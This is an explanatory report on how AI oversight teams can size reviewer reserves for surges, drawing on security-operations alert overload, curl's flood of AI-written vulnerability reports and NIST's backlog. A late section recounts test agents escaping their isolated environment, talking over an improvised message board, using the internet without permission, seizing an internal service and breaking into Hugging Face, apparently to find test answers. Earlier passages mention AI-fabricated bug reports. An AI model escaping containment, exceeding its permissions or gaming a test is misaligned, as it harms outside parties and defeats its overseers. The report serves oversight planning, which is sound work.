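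Like Amazon, Facebook's parent company Meta creates work for others by being cautious. At a trial in March 2026, New Mexico officials described many of the tips they get from Meta as "trash". A Meta executive blamed federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). An AI company's monitoring team could likewise keep its own queue short by escalating every doubtful case to the incident team.

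### How far moderation resembles AI oversight

Content moderation and AI oversight pipelines have the same structure, but moderators deal with much more repetition. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, so software could match the rest to files it already had. Agents' logs are rarely identical, so if a new model misbehaves in a hundred different ways, reviewers may have to read a hundred logs.

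Mistakes also have different consequences in content moderation and agent oversight. YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video almost exactly as it was, and removing a harmful post after a day still prevents later views. An agent's irreversible action may do all its damage at once, and blocking an agent by mistake often does more harm than temporarily removing a video. YouTube's choice to remove first is therefore a better model for dangerous, irreversible actions than for everything an agent does.

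Current AI models are much better at interpreting context than the classifiers of 2020, so a company that used them without human reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes than YouTube did. They could also take over more of the work in an emergency, as long as whatever caused the surge doesn't affect them.

AI review teams are much smaller than Facebook's. If an AI company has five people who can judge a serious case, one illness or urgent incident can remove a fifth of its capacity. It also has fewer outsiders to catch what it misses. Facebook's software didn't flag the Christchurch broadcast and viewers didn't report it, so the police had to tell Facebook. When an AI agent works inside a company's systems, there may be nobody outside who can see what it is doing.

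## What happened when security teams were flooded with alerts

Social media companies were overloaded for a day in one case and for months in another. For years, many corporate security teams have received more alerts each day than they can read. Their work is closer to AI oversight than content moderation is, and their experience suggests what happens to spare capacity in a team that never catches up.

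### How a security operations center works

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intruders. Sensors record what happens on laptops, servers and network connections. Software compares these records with known attack patterns or with the network's normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. First-level analysts quickly decide which alerts are harmless, and more experienced staff investigate the rest. An alert is therefore much like a flag in an AI oversight pipeline.

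The typical security operations center has ten full-time staff, and 79% of centers operate around the clock, according to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. If ten people each work 40 hours a week, a center that is always open has fewer than three on duty on average, and some of them have other jobs, such as maintaining the sensors. About 41% of centers use an outside firm for at least part of the first check on alerts.

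Most alerts are false mainly because attacks are rare, as are the harmful agent actions discussed earlier. Many alerts are also accurate but harmless. An administrator scanning the network for weak points looks much like an intruder doing the same. The companies that write detection software also have more to lose from a missed attack than from a false alarm. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports a Vectra AI survey in which 59% of security professionals thought vendors flood them with meaningless alerts to avoid blame for breaches.

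The problem seems to be getting worse. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false alarms as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. One in five said false alarms turned up more than 80% of the time, up from 13%.

### How many alerts nobody investigates

In recent surveys, the share of alerts that nobody investigates ranges from 28% to 63%. The lowest figure comes from Prophet Security, whose marketing director presents it in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* reports a mid-2025 survey by the research firm Omdia of organizations with more than 750 employees. The Ponemon Institute ran another survey for the company Crogl, according to TechSpective.

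| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Average alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | AI platform for security operations | 250 | Nearly 1,000 | 28% |
| Microsoft | Security software, among much else | 300 | – | 42% |
| Vectra AI | AI tools that detect attacks | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Crogl | AI platform for security operations | – | 4,330 | 63% |

All four sponsors sell products marketed as relief for overloaded analysts, so they benefit if readers conclude that people can't keep up. But since they share this interest, it doesn't explain why their figures differ so much.

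One likely reason is the size of the organizations. Half of those in Prophet's survey get about 100 alerts a day or fewer, and a small center can more easily read everything. The method of averaging also matters. Suppose nine organizations each get 100 alerts a day and ignore 20% of them, while a tenth gets 5,000 and ignores 60%. A survey could correctly report either that the average organization ignores 24% of its alerts or that 54% of all alerts are ignored.

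The surveys' respondents also seem to mean different things by "investigate". The average organization in Crogl's survey has seven people for its 4,330 daily alerts and investigates 37% of them. If all seven spent eight hours a day only on investigations, they would have about two minutes for each one. Prophet's respondents reported an average of 75 minutes per investigation, and at that pace seven people could finish only 45 a day. So Crogl's respondents probably counted a quick look, or a check by software, as an investigation.

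Finally, a center can reduce its unread alerts by generating fewer alerts. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate what it found. An AI company does the same when it raises its flagging threshold to match the number of flags its reviewers can handle. All of these figures are respondents' own estimates, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) notes this about Prophet's.

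The SANS surveys are a steadier source because SANS has asked the same profession similar questions for ten years, although these surveys also have commercial sponsors. They are still not conclusive. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the AI vendor TandemTrace, says the 2025 survey found that two thirds of teams can't keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but neither figure appears in the survey's published report.

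The SANS surveys suggest why the true share is so hard to find. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that the number of incidents handled was the most widely reported measure of a center's work for the tenth year running, and the main one for setting its budget. That number depends on what analysts get through, so it doesn't measure the alerts they never open. A center can be overloaded for years without its managers seeing a figure that shows it. In the same survey, 59% of security executives said management pays close attention to the center's hiring needs, but only 32% of the people who work there agreed.

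### Why 4,500 alerts need 94 analysts

The SANS paper on AI-human collaboration calculates that a mid-sized organization would need nearly 94 analysts to review every alert it receives. Such an organization gets 4,500 alerts a day, which would take 750 hours to review at ten minutes each. An analyst who works eight hours without a break can review 48.

Even this figure is too low. If alerts arrive every day and analysts work five days a week, the organization must employ about 131 people to have 94 at work each day. Those 94 would also be busy 99.7% of the time, leaving almost no spare capacity to absorb the random variation described earlier.

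The typical center has ten people. If all ten were at work and did nothing but read alerts, they could get through 480 a day, or 11% of the total. Suppose their manager hires two more analysts as a reserve for surges. Few managers would let the two sit idle while 4,020 alerts go unread, and doing so would be hard to defend after a breach. So the two start reading alerts as well, which raises coverage from 11% to 13% but leaves all twelve analysts busy when an attack begins.

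Routine work will therefore tend to use up a small reserve wherever ordinary load already exceeds capacity. To prevent this, a center first has to decide which alerts it will review and have enough staff to review them on ordinary days. The same applies to an AI company whose only reviewer reads 50 of 10,000 suspicious cases a week. If the company hires a second reviewer without deciding what that person is for, the new reviewer will probably just read another 50.

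The extra reading doesn't have to use up the reserve if reviewers can drop it immediately in an emergency. Some security centers already plan this way.

### Modeling the center as a queue

Rajesh Ganesan, Sushil Jajodia, Ankit Shah and Hasan Cam have studied when a center should call in extra analysts in a series of papers. The first of these to consider on-call staff, *Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues, 2016), defined risk as the percentage of significant alerts that analysts don't examine thoroughly. It compared a fixed workforce, sized for the average day, with the same workforce plus on-call analysts, who were added when the model predicted more alerts. The workforce with on-call analysts had less risk overall, and its risk varied less from day to day. Some of the improvement may simply come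 from having more people.

The later papers measure delay instead. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built with the US Army Research Laboratory. The center gets 1,919 alerts an hour, and its analysts can do a quick first check on 1,920. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of this check should ideally be an hour or less, and anything above four hours is unacceptable.

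Analysts at the center spend 80% of their time on alerts, which gives it a capacity of 1,920 alerts an hour, only one more than the load. At that rate, clearing a backlog of 1,000 alerts would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The center has slack in the other 20% of analysts' time, which goes to reports, training and writing new detection patterns. If they put all of that aside, capacity rises to 2,400 an hour and the same backlog takes about two hours to clear. The center's managers said they would use this time first, then help with the alerts themselves, and only then bring in on-call analysts.

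The center has its analysts spend a fifth of their time on work that can wait, such as writing detection patterns. When alerts surge, they switch to reviewing alerts, which increases review capacity by 25%. This is cheaper than paying people to sit idle, but it works only for short surges. Detection patterns help keep false alarms down, so a center that stops writing them for months may end up with more alerts.

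The on-call reserve in the model is small. For each two-week period, the center can buy 28,800 extra checks, about 4.5% of its normal load. At the model's speed of 15 seconds per check, this is 120 hours of work. Every hour, a program decides how many checks to buy. It considers three things:

- how many alerts are waiting
- how much of the two weeks is left
- how much of the reserve is left

The program uses reinforcement learning, trying decisions in many simulated two-week periods and keeping what works. It loses points as the average delay rises from one hour to four and gains points for saving some of the reserve for later.

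In simulated attacks, the program usually kept delays acceptable if the extra alerts did not exceed the reserve, but it failed in many hours when they exceeded it by just 10%. The researchers also tested a simple rule that sets a maximum backlog and, whenever the queue exceeds it, adds just enough checks to bring the queue back to that limit. The rule led to longer delays than the program did, but managers can understand it and check that it is working. The researchers considered it a serious candidate for real use. A small AI review team would probably also do better with such a rule, since it has too little data to train a program.

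How early to act depends on whether the extra help gets used up. A version of the program that the researchers retrained against a harder attack let the backlog grow a little more before using the reserve. In *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues studied organizations with several centers, where a busy center can send alerts to a quieter one. They found that moving small numbers of alerts early and often worked better than waiting until one center was in trouble. The two results are compatible because an on-call hour can't be recovered once it is used, while a center that takes on another's alerts today can send some back tomorrow.

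That paper also mentions a cause of surges that AI companies could easily overlook. If the link between a sensor and the center breaks, alerts pile up at the sensor and arrive all at once when someone repairs the link. Reviewers would face the same kind of surge if an AI monitor went down for a few hours and then worked through the stored logs.

A reserve also can't make up for poor planning of the regular team. In *Optimizing Alert Data Management Processes at a Cyber Security Operations Center*, Ganesan, Shah and colleagues (2019) first set the number and skills of the regular analysts, then assign them to sensors, and only then consider extra help. They find that these decisions depend heavily on one another. In *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2020) argue that centers can't afford to keep expanding their own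 staff, and model a center that hires analysts by the hour from a large outside pool. Its contracts limit both how long a batch of alerts may take and how many real threats the analysts may miss. Without the second limit, an outside firm could meet any deadline by checking less carefully.

All of these results come from simulations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the model of several centers represents analysts simplistically. In the Army model, every first check takes the same time, and tired analysts don't make more mistakes. The models are therefore more useful for deciding when to call people in than for predicting how many attacks a center will catch.

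### The alert that Target did not act on

A center can also miss an attack after someone has seen the alert. In November 2013, intruders got into the network of the US retailer Target and installed software on its cash registers that copied customers' card details. A March 2014 staff report for the US Senate's Commerce Committee reconstructs what happened next, partly from press accounts.

On November 30, the intruders installed a second program to send the stolen data out of the network. Target's detection software flagged it as malicious, then issued more alerts when the intruders installed new versions on December 2, the day the data began to leave. The security team did not respond. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but the team had reportedly turned that function off. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12 and removed most of the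 malicious software three days later. The intruders took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

Target said in 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. So at least some of the evidence reached people who could have acted. Two days passed between the first alert and the first theft of data, so even a team with a day-long backlog could have stopped the theft.

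The main problem therefore seems to have been a failure of trust or judgment. Workload may have contributed, since people who see many false alarms come to expect more. But a larger team with the same expectations could well have made the same decision.

The two failures need different remedies. If nobody opened the alert, the center needs more analysts, fewer alerts or a better way to prioritize them. If an analyst opened it and dismissed it, the center needs clearer alerts and analysts with the time and authority to follow them up. Surveys often mix the two. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had "ignored or never investigated" later turned out to matter, which could describe either failure. A review team can tell them apart by recording who opened each flag, for how long, and what they decided.

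People can disagree widely about the same alerts. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gave three analysts at one organization an identical set. One escalated 62% of the alerts, another 24% and the third 17%. They averaged less than two seconds per alert, much faster than in real work, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But if reviewers differ even half as much on an AI company's flags, the load on its incident team will depend on which reviewers are on duty. Calling in reserve reviewers could then cause a second surge further down the pipeline.

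### Are better filters worth more than analysts?

In Vectra AI's survey, 55% of security professionals said that more effective tools would better relieve their workload, while 36% said more analysts would. If a filter correctly removed 90% of the 4,500 alerts in the SANS example, reviewing the other 450 would take 75 hours a day. Ten analysts could then do the work of 94, a larger gain than any realistic increase in staff would bring.

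Software that speeds up each investigation can also have a large effect. The centers in Prophet's survey that already use AI reported that it cut investigation time by about a third on average. A team that needs a third less time per alert can investigate 50% more of them. If it used to investigate 72% of its alerts, it could now investigate them all, as long as the AI's mistakes don't create extra work. A team of ten would need to hire five more people to get the same result. Crowley's 2026 survey found that technology budgets also move faster than approvals for new staff.

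The *Constraint-Aware* study offers some support from outside the surveys. Two analysts each reviewed a selection of alerts that software had ranked well, and every alert they escalated was real. This shows that good ranking can prevent wasted effort, but it doesn't show how many attacks the ranking left out.

Fewer alerts don't always mean less work. The average number of alerts in Vectra AI's survey fell by 22% between 2024 and 2025, but respondents still spent two and a half hours a day sorting them, and 51% said their tools added to their workload. Many attempts to build better tools also fail. In Prophet's survey, 46% of the centers that had tried to build their own AI tools had dropped or replaced them, or had never put them to use.

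The bigger problem for a team preparing for surges is that a filter is tuned on past traffic and could fail if an unusual attack looks different.

The first way a filter can fail is by letting too much through. Suppose the filter in the example normally removes 90% of alerts, but removes only half when an attack or new software makes everything look unfamiliar. Analysts would get 2,250 alerts a day instead of 450, even if the total before filtering stayed the same. The center would need 47 analysts, but it has only ten because it staffed for the normal filtering rate.

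The second is to discard the attack. Nick Mitropoulos, a SANS instructor whom Crowley quotes in the 2026 survey, warns that a model trained on known threats can be most confident in the cases that fool it most. Microsoft makes a similar point, citing the finding that 52% of genuine alerts involve known vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence because most attacks may really use known vulnerabilities. Prophet's survey is more useful. Many centers do "threat hunting", in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert, and 38% of respondents said a hunt had found malicious activity that their detection tools had missed. The share was 49% among those who hunted at least weekly.

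Filters and analysts are partly complements, because a good filter gives analysts time to hunt for threats it misses. An overloaded team doesn't have that time. In a surge, the analysts who were hunting can switch to reading alerts.

A team can often detect the first kind of failure early by tracking the share of alerts the filter removes each hour. If that share suddenly drops from 90% to 80%, the analysts' load has doubled, and someone should find out why before the queue gets long. The second kind of failure leaves that share unchanged or raises it, so the team also has to keep reading a sample of the alerts the filter removes.

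## Surges that more capable AI has already caused

Security operations centers have had too many alerts for years. In 2026, better AI models took only months to overload the people who check reports of vulnerabilities, or flaws that attackers could exploit, in widely used software. This is probably the closest example so far of what a jump in AI capability could do to an AI oversight team. Vulnerability reviewers and AI oversight reviewers both need expert judgment to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and neither group can ignore its backlog just because most of it is minor. But an AI company can pause its own agents, while vulnerability reviewers can't pause the outsiders who send them reports.

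The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, TVs and many online services, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations. A team of seven experienced maintainers handles its security reports.

### From worthless reports to good ones

In September 2025 the curl team got three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Someone usually answered within an hour, but assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports did not describe a real security problem.

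AI had made up many of the vulnerabilities reported to curl. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. At the time, curl had a bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. Sending unchecked AI output took almost no effort and might earn money. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

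Even so, the volume of reports doubled again in March, but their quality was now high, and the share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In October, about 10 reports a day arrived for several days in a row, and sorting them took Stenberg most of a week, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

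| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | A small fraction |
| Spring 2026 | Rising to more than 7 a week | About 15–16% |
| July 2026 | None accepted | – |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | – |
| November 5, 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

AI is almost certainly the main cause of the rise in reports to curl. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg reports that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and people had used AI for every one. Changes at curl, such as the end of the bounty, can't explain the rise, because Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects with the same problem, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

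### Why better reports take longer

A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function fairly quickly. If the function exists and the bug is real, someone has to reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. In his October slides, Stenberg still gives hours to days as the time for each report, but adds that "Higher quality reports take more time". AI-written reports are also hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

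The arrival rate and the review time per report both went up, and the workload is the product of the two. Stenberg gives no measured times, so nobody can calculate how much curl's workload grew. But even at four hours each, 10 reports a day would keep five people busy full-time, and the team's members also have other work.

Microsoft has the same problem on a larger scale. Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, summarizes a talk about Microsoft's queue in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026). Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but the number of these reports had still risen from at most 420 a month to about 2,400. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so disproving these reports takes the full-time work of about 15 people.

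Finding possible flaws has become much cheaper than checking them. In an example from the company Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's slides, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan.

For each confirmed vulnerability, the maintainers then have to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. In late May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, with half the release cycle still to go.

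### How curl tried to keep up

The curl team first made time for security reports by taking it from other work, and proposed features and improvements piled up. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all day on the reports and working longer hours than ever before. The Army-model security center also planned to take time from its analysts' other duties during a surge, but for hours rather than months.

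In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from paying support customers. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed pending code and improved the documentation. One person emailed Stenberg a report privately, and he ignored it. No new companies bought a support contract to keep access to the team during the break, which suggests that commercial users weren't very worried.

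At more than one a day, a month's pause holds back 30 or more reports. Some of these were bound to arrive in August, though Stenberg expected more duplicates among them than usual. The pause also left any undiscovered flaws in place while attackers could use AI to look for them. When curl reopened, Stenberg doubted that attackers had gained much but said it was too early to know.

In October, the team released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One was its first since 2023 with a severity of HIGH, the second-highest of its four levels. Anthropic had found that one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. The team moved the release forward by a few weeks so that users would get the fix sooner. If Anthropic had sent the report in July, the report would probably have waited until August.

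The curl team's most unusual change took effect on October 26, when it began requiring people to submit reports of LOW or MEDIUM severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that this doesn't reduce the work per report but may spread it among more people. Attackers get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix comes out. The policy depends on a quick first check of severity, which seems feasible because the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions below HIGH.

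Ten days later, on November 5, the curl team received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free Anthropic scanning service in which it had enrolled the project. That was about as many as curl received in three months at its September 2025 rate. Stenberg added them to the public tracker over several days to protect the team. Within nine days, the maintainers had reached a first verdict on nearly all of them.

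Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the final count for the scanner's 45 reports: five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that weren't bugs, and one whose proposed change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 reports described something worth fixing, but the scanner greatly overstated how many were security problems. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

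The figures aren't fully comparable, because the team had also become stricter about what it called a LOW vulnerability. This resembles an AI company raising its flagging threshold when reviewers can't keep up. The team still read, and often fixed, bugs that no longer qualified, so the change mainly saved it the work of writing advisories.

### Ninety-nine reports from thousands of findings

The companies that run AI scanners could check more of the findings before sending them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, present a pilot by the software platform GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft. AI scans of six open-source projects produced thousands of possible flaws, and the companies' researchers narrowed these down to 99 verified reports, which they sent to the projects privately. The Taiwanese news report 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub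 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A Microsoft AI model scans a project's code.
2. GitHub's security researchers remove duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers check by hand that the remaining problems are real, and work out fixes.
4. The project's maintainers get a private report with a suggested fix.

The manual checks took about two days per project. That is about one hour of work for each of the 99 reports if one researcher did the checks, or about seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days.

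A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes before repairs could begin. At that pace, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports. The pilot therefore saved the maintainers far more time than a few more volunteers could have given them.

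However, it moved part of the work to seven Microsoft researchers, who can check only a limited number of projects. The published figures also don't show how many of the discarded findings were real vulnerabilities. Microsoft announced a new security model alongside the pilot, so it had a commercial reason to present the results favorably.

By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. An AI company could have the same problem if it adds reviewers but not incident responders. The reviewers would confirm serious cases sooner, but those cases would then wait for a responder.

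### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, questions whether teams should try to answer every report. For years, researchers who reported a flaw privately told the project something it didn't know and stayed silent until it had a fix. In return, the project owed them a quick answer and public credit.

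Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that vulnerability reports are not worth much now because maintainers can find the same flaws by running an AI model themselves. Attackers can do the same, so they no longer need to wait for a public announcement. Time to work out which findings are real is scarce, and a stranger can't help much with that. Valsorda at first thought that curl's July pause went too far, but could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

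Ellis is more worried about turning people away. Checking a false report takes an hour, but dismissing a real one leaves the flaw in place, discourages the researcher from reporting again, and risks a dishonest person finding it next. He accepts limits on submissions only to buy time. But he admits that Bugcrowd and others designed their queues never to miss a real vulnerability, so a skilled person looked at every plausible report. This stops working when AI can produce plausible reports in huge numbers.

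Valsorda's argument is persuasive for curl because anyone can scan its public code, but it applies less well to AI oversight. Outsiders can't read an AI company's internal logs, but they may see consequences the company can't. If a customer reports that an agent deleted a database, the company can't get the same information by running another model over its own records. Such reports probably still deserve priority, while a stranger's AI-generated list of possible weaknesses can wait with the company's own scans.

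### What NIST stopped doing

A longer-running overload affects the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST maintains. Each publicly listed vulnerability gets a CVE number. NIST's analysts used to add details to every entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use these details to decide what to fix first.

NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. A backlog developed in early 2024, and NIST never cleared it. In 2025 its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year. At 29% annual growth, submissions would outgrow a 45% increase in capacity in less than a year and a half. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were already nearly a third higher than a year before.

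On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every reported vulnerability. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), it now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those that affect federal systems, and those in critical software. The agency still publishes the other entries but doesn't schedule them for analysis. Its analysts no longer add their own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and they now reanalyze a changed entry only if they know the change matters.

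Finally, NIST moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled". A chart of the backlog would therefore show a sudden improvement, even though no one had read the entries. NIST was open about the change, and users can request a particular entry by email. Known exploited vulnerabilities weren't in the backlog because the agency had always handled those first.

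AI explains only part of this rise. Submissions had been growing for years before AI models could find many real vulnerabilities, and NIST says rising submissions are only one reason it couldn't clear the backlog. But better AI is now adding to the load of a team that was already behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, saying the ability to keep up "is just not there".

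### The alert before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's reviewers had to interpret new behavior by AI agents. The company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen several earlier signs.

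- **May 26:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, who were using a message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
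- **July 5:** After an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests two days later.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19:** A further alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in the next day.

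The on-call staff had the June alert two weeks before the break-in. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents found another way onto the internet within days of the repairs in July. Someone probably also had to recognize that the problem included the agents' behavior, not only the weaknesses they exploited.

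### A shortage of people, time or judgment?

Responders investigated the June alert and correctly identified where the activity came from, so the alert was not lost in an unread backlog. It also came early enough to be useful, because two weeks would have been enough to stop the tests and examine the agents' logs.

That leaves an error of judgment as the most likely failure. In a test of hacking skills, staff expect agents to do things that would look alarming elsewhere, so the responders may have assumed the behavior was harmless because it had a plausible explanation. Target's security team similarly evaluated the alert it received and set it aside. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

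The staff may also have lacked information. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it again in June. The people on call in June may not have known about the May observations. If they didn't, each group judged its own observation in isolation when it should have been looking at a pattern.

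Lack of time may still have contributed. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on call, how many other alerts they had that day, or how long they spent on this one. A responder with 20 other alerts might accept the first reasonable explanation instead of asking colleagues whether they had seen anything similar. Who made the final decision is also unclear. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against the need to stop, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined there was no need. The case is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI needed more reviewers, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had enough.

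The delay did further harm because the company was still training models. The research model behind most of the intrusion was trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication and for probing their surroundings. A late review can therefore let a model learn behavior that reviewers should have stopped.

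On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems in the meantime. OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

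The new rule should help when reviewers run out of time, because doubt now leads to a pause. It might not have helped in June if the responders were confident the activity was an acceptable part of the test. OpenAI also says its current monitor for agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received an alert two weeks before, so another would have helped only if they had judged it differently.

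These changes will also create work. OpenAI wants its monitors to cover every use of a model that has access to tools, including training and tests that it previously watched less closely. This wider coverage will probably produce more flags even if the agents behave no worse.

### Which rises lasted, and how much warning they gave

Most of these overloads were lasting rises.

| What changed | Temporary or lasting | Warning |
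|---|---|---|
| Worthless reports to curl | Temporary, but lasted about a year | Months of gradual growth |
| Good reports to curl | Lasting so far | About seven months from the first rise to the October peak |
| Anthropic's 45 findings | Temporary | About a week after curl enrolled |
| Entries in NIST's database | Lasting | Years |
| New behavior by OpenAI's agents | Probably lasting, with no known rise in alerts | 46 days from the first observation, 14 from the June alert |

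Worthless reports made it hard to see that a lasting rise in reports had begun. In February 2026, a manager who looked only at the number of reports could have expected the load to fall once the bounty ended. The contents of the reports were a better guide. By April, curl had received reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate, most of them made with AI and of high quality, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* predicted that the pace would increase further.

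Slack would have kept curl from falling behind for a few more months at most. Its load doubled in the eight months from September 2025 to May 2026. If the load grew steadily, a team with 50% slack would have fallen behind in less than five months, and sooner if reviews also took longer. That was enough time to train someone, but curl had no money to hire. Stenberg asked companies for funding in May and did not expect much to change. Stenberg (2026) lists as many security team members that spring as the previous autumn. Spare capacity was more useful for the batch of 45, which the team could work through in days.

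An AI company should get more warning before its own releases than curl did, because it knows the date and can test the model first. But its review load may also be less likely to recede, because agents can produce new flags for as long as they keep working. By contrast, Stenberg expects the wave of vulnerability reports to slow eventually, with good reason, since many of the bugs are old and a fixed bug doesn't need another report.

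## Choosing the kind and size of reserve

A company can get extra review capacity for surges from five sources: spare hours among its regular reviewers, employees from other teams trained to review flags, on-call specialists, contractors from an outside firm, and AI models that do some of the reviewing. The table gives rough estimates for a company like the one in the running example.

| Reserve | Time to start | Cost | Skill | What could disable it |
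|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare hours in the regular team | Minutes | Full pay all year | High for familiar cases | Fatigue, illness, routine work |
| Cross-trained staff | Under an hour in the daytime | Training, and delays to their own work | Good for routine flags | The same event keeps their own team busy |
| On-call specialists | Half an hour to a few hours | A retainer, plus a high rate for hours worked | High for rare, serious cases | Two emergencies at once |
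| Contractors | Hours with a contract in place, otherwise weeks | Low until they work | Low at first | Loss of access to the logs, other clients' surges |
| AI reviewers | Minutes | Low per flag | Good for familiar cases, uncertain for new ones | Outages, errors they share with the monitor |

### Four ways to add people

Only the regular team's spare hours help in the first minutes of a surge, but on-call staff can still prevent most of the backlog. Suppose flags double to 80 an hour for eight hours, as in the earlier example. If the ten reviewers on duty can call in six more, who need three hours to start, the backlog peaks at 90 flags instead of 240. If the six stay on after the surge ends, the team clears the backlog in a little over two hours instead of 24.

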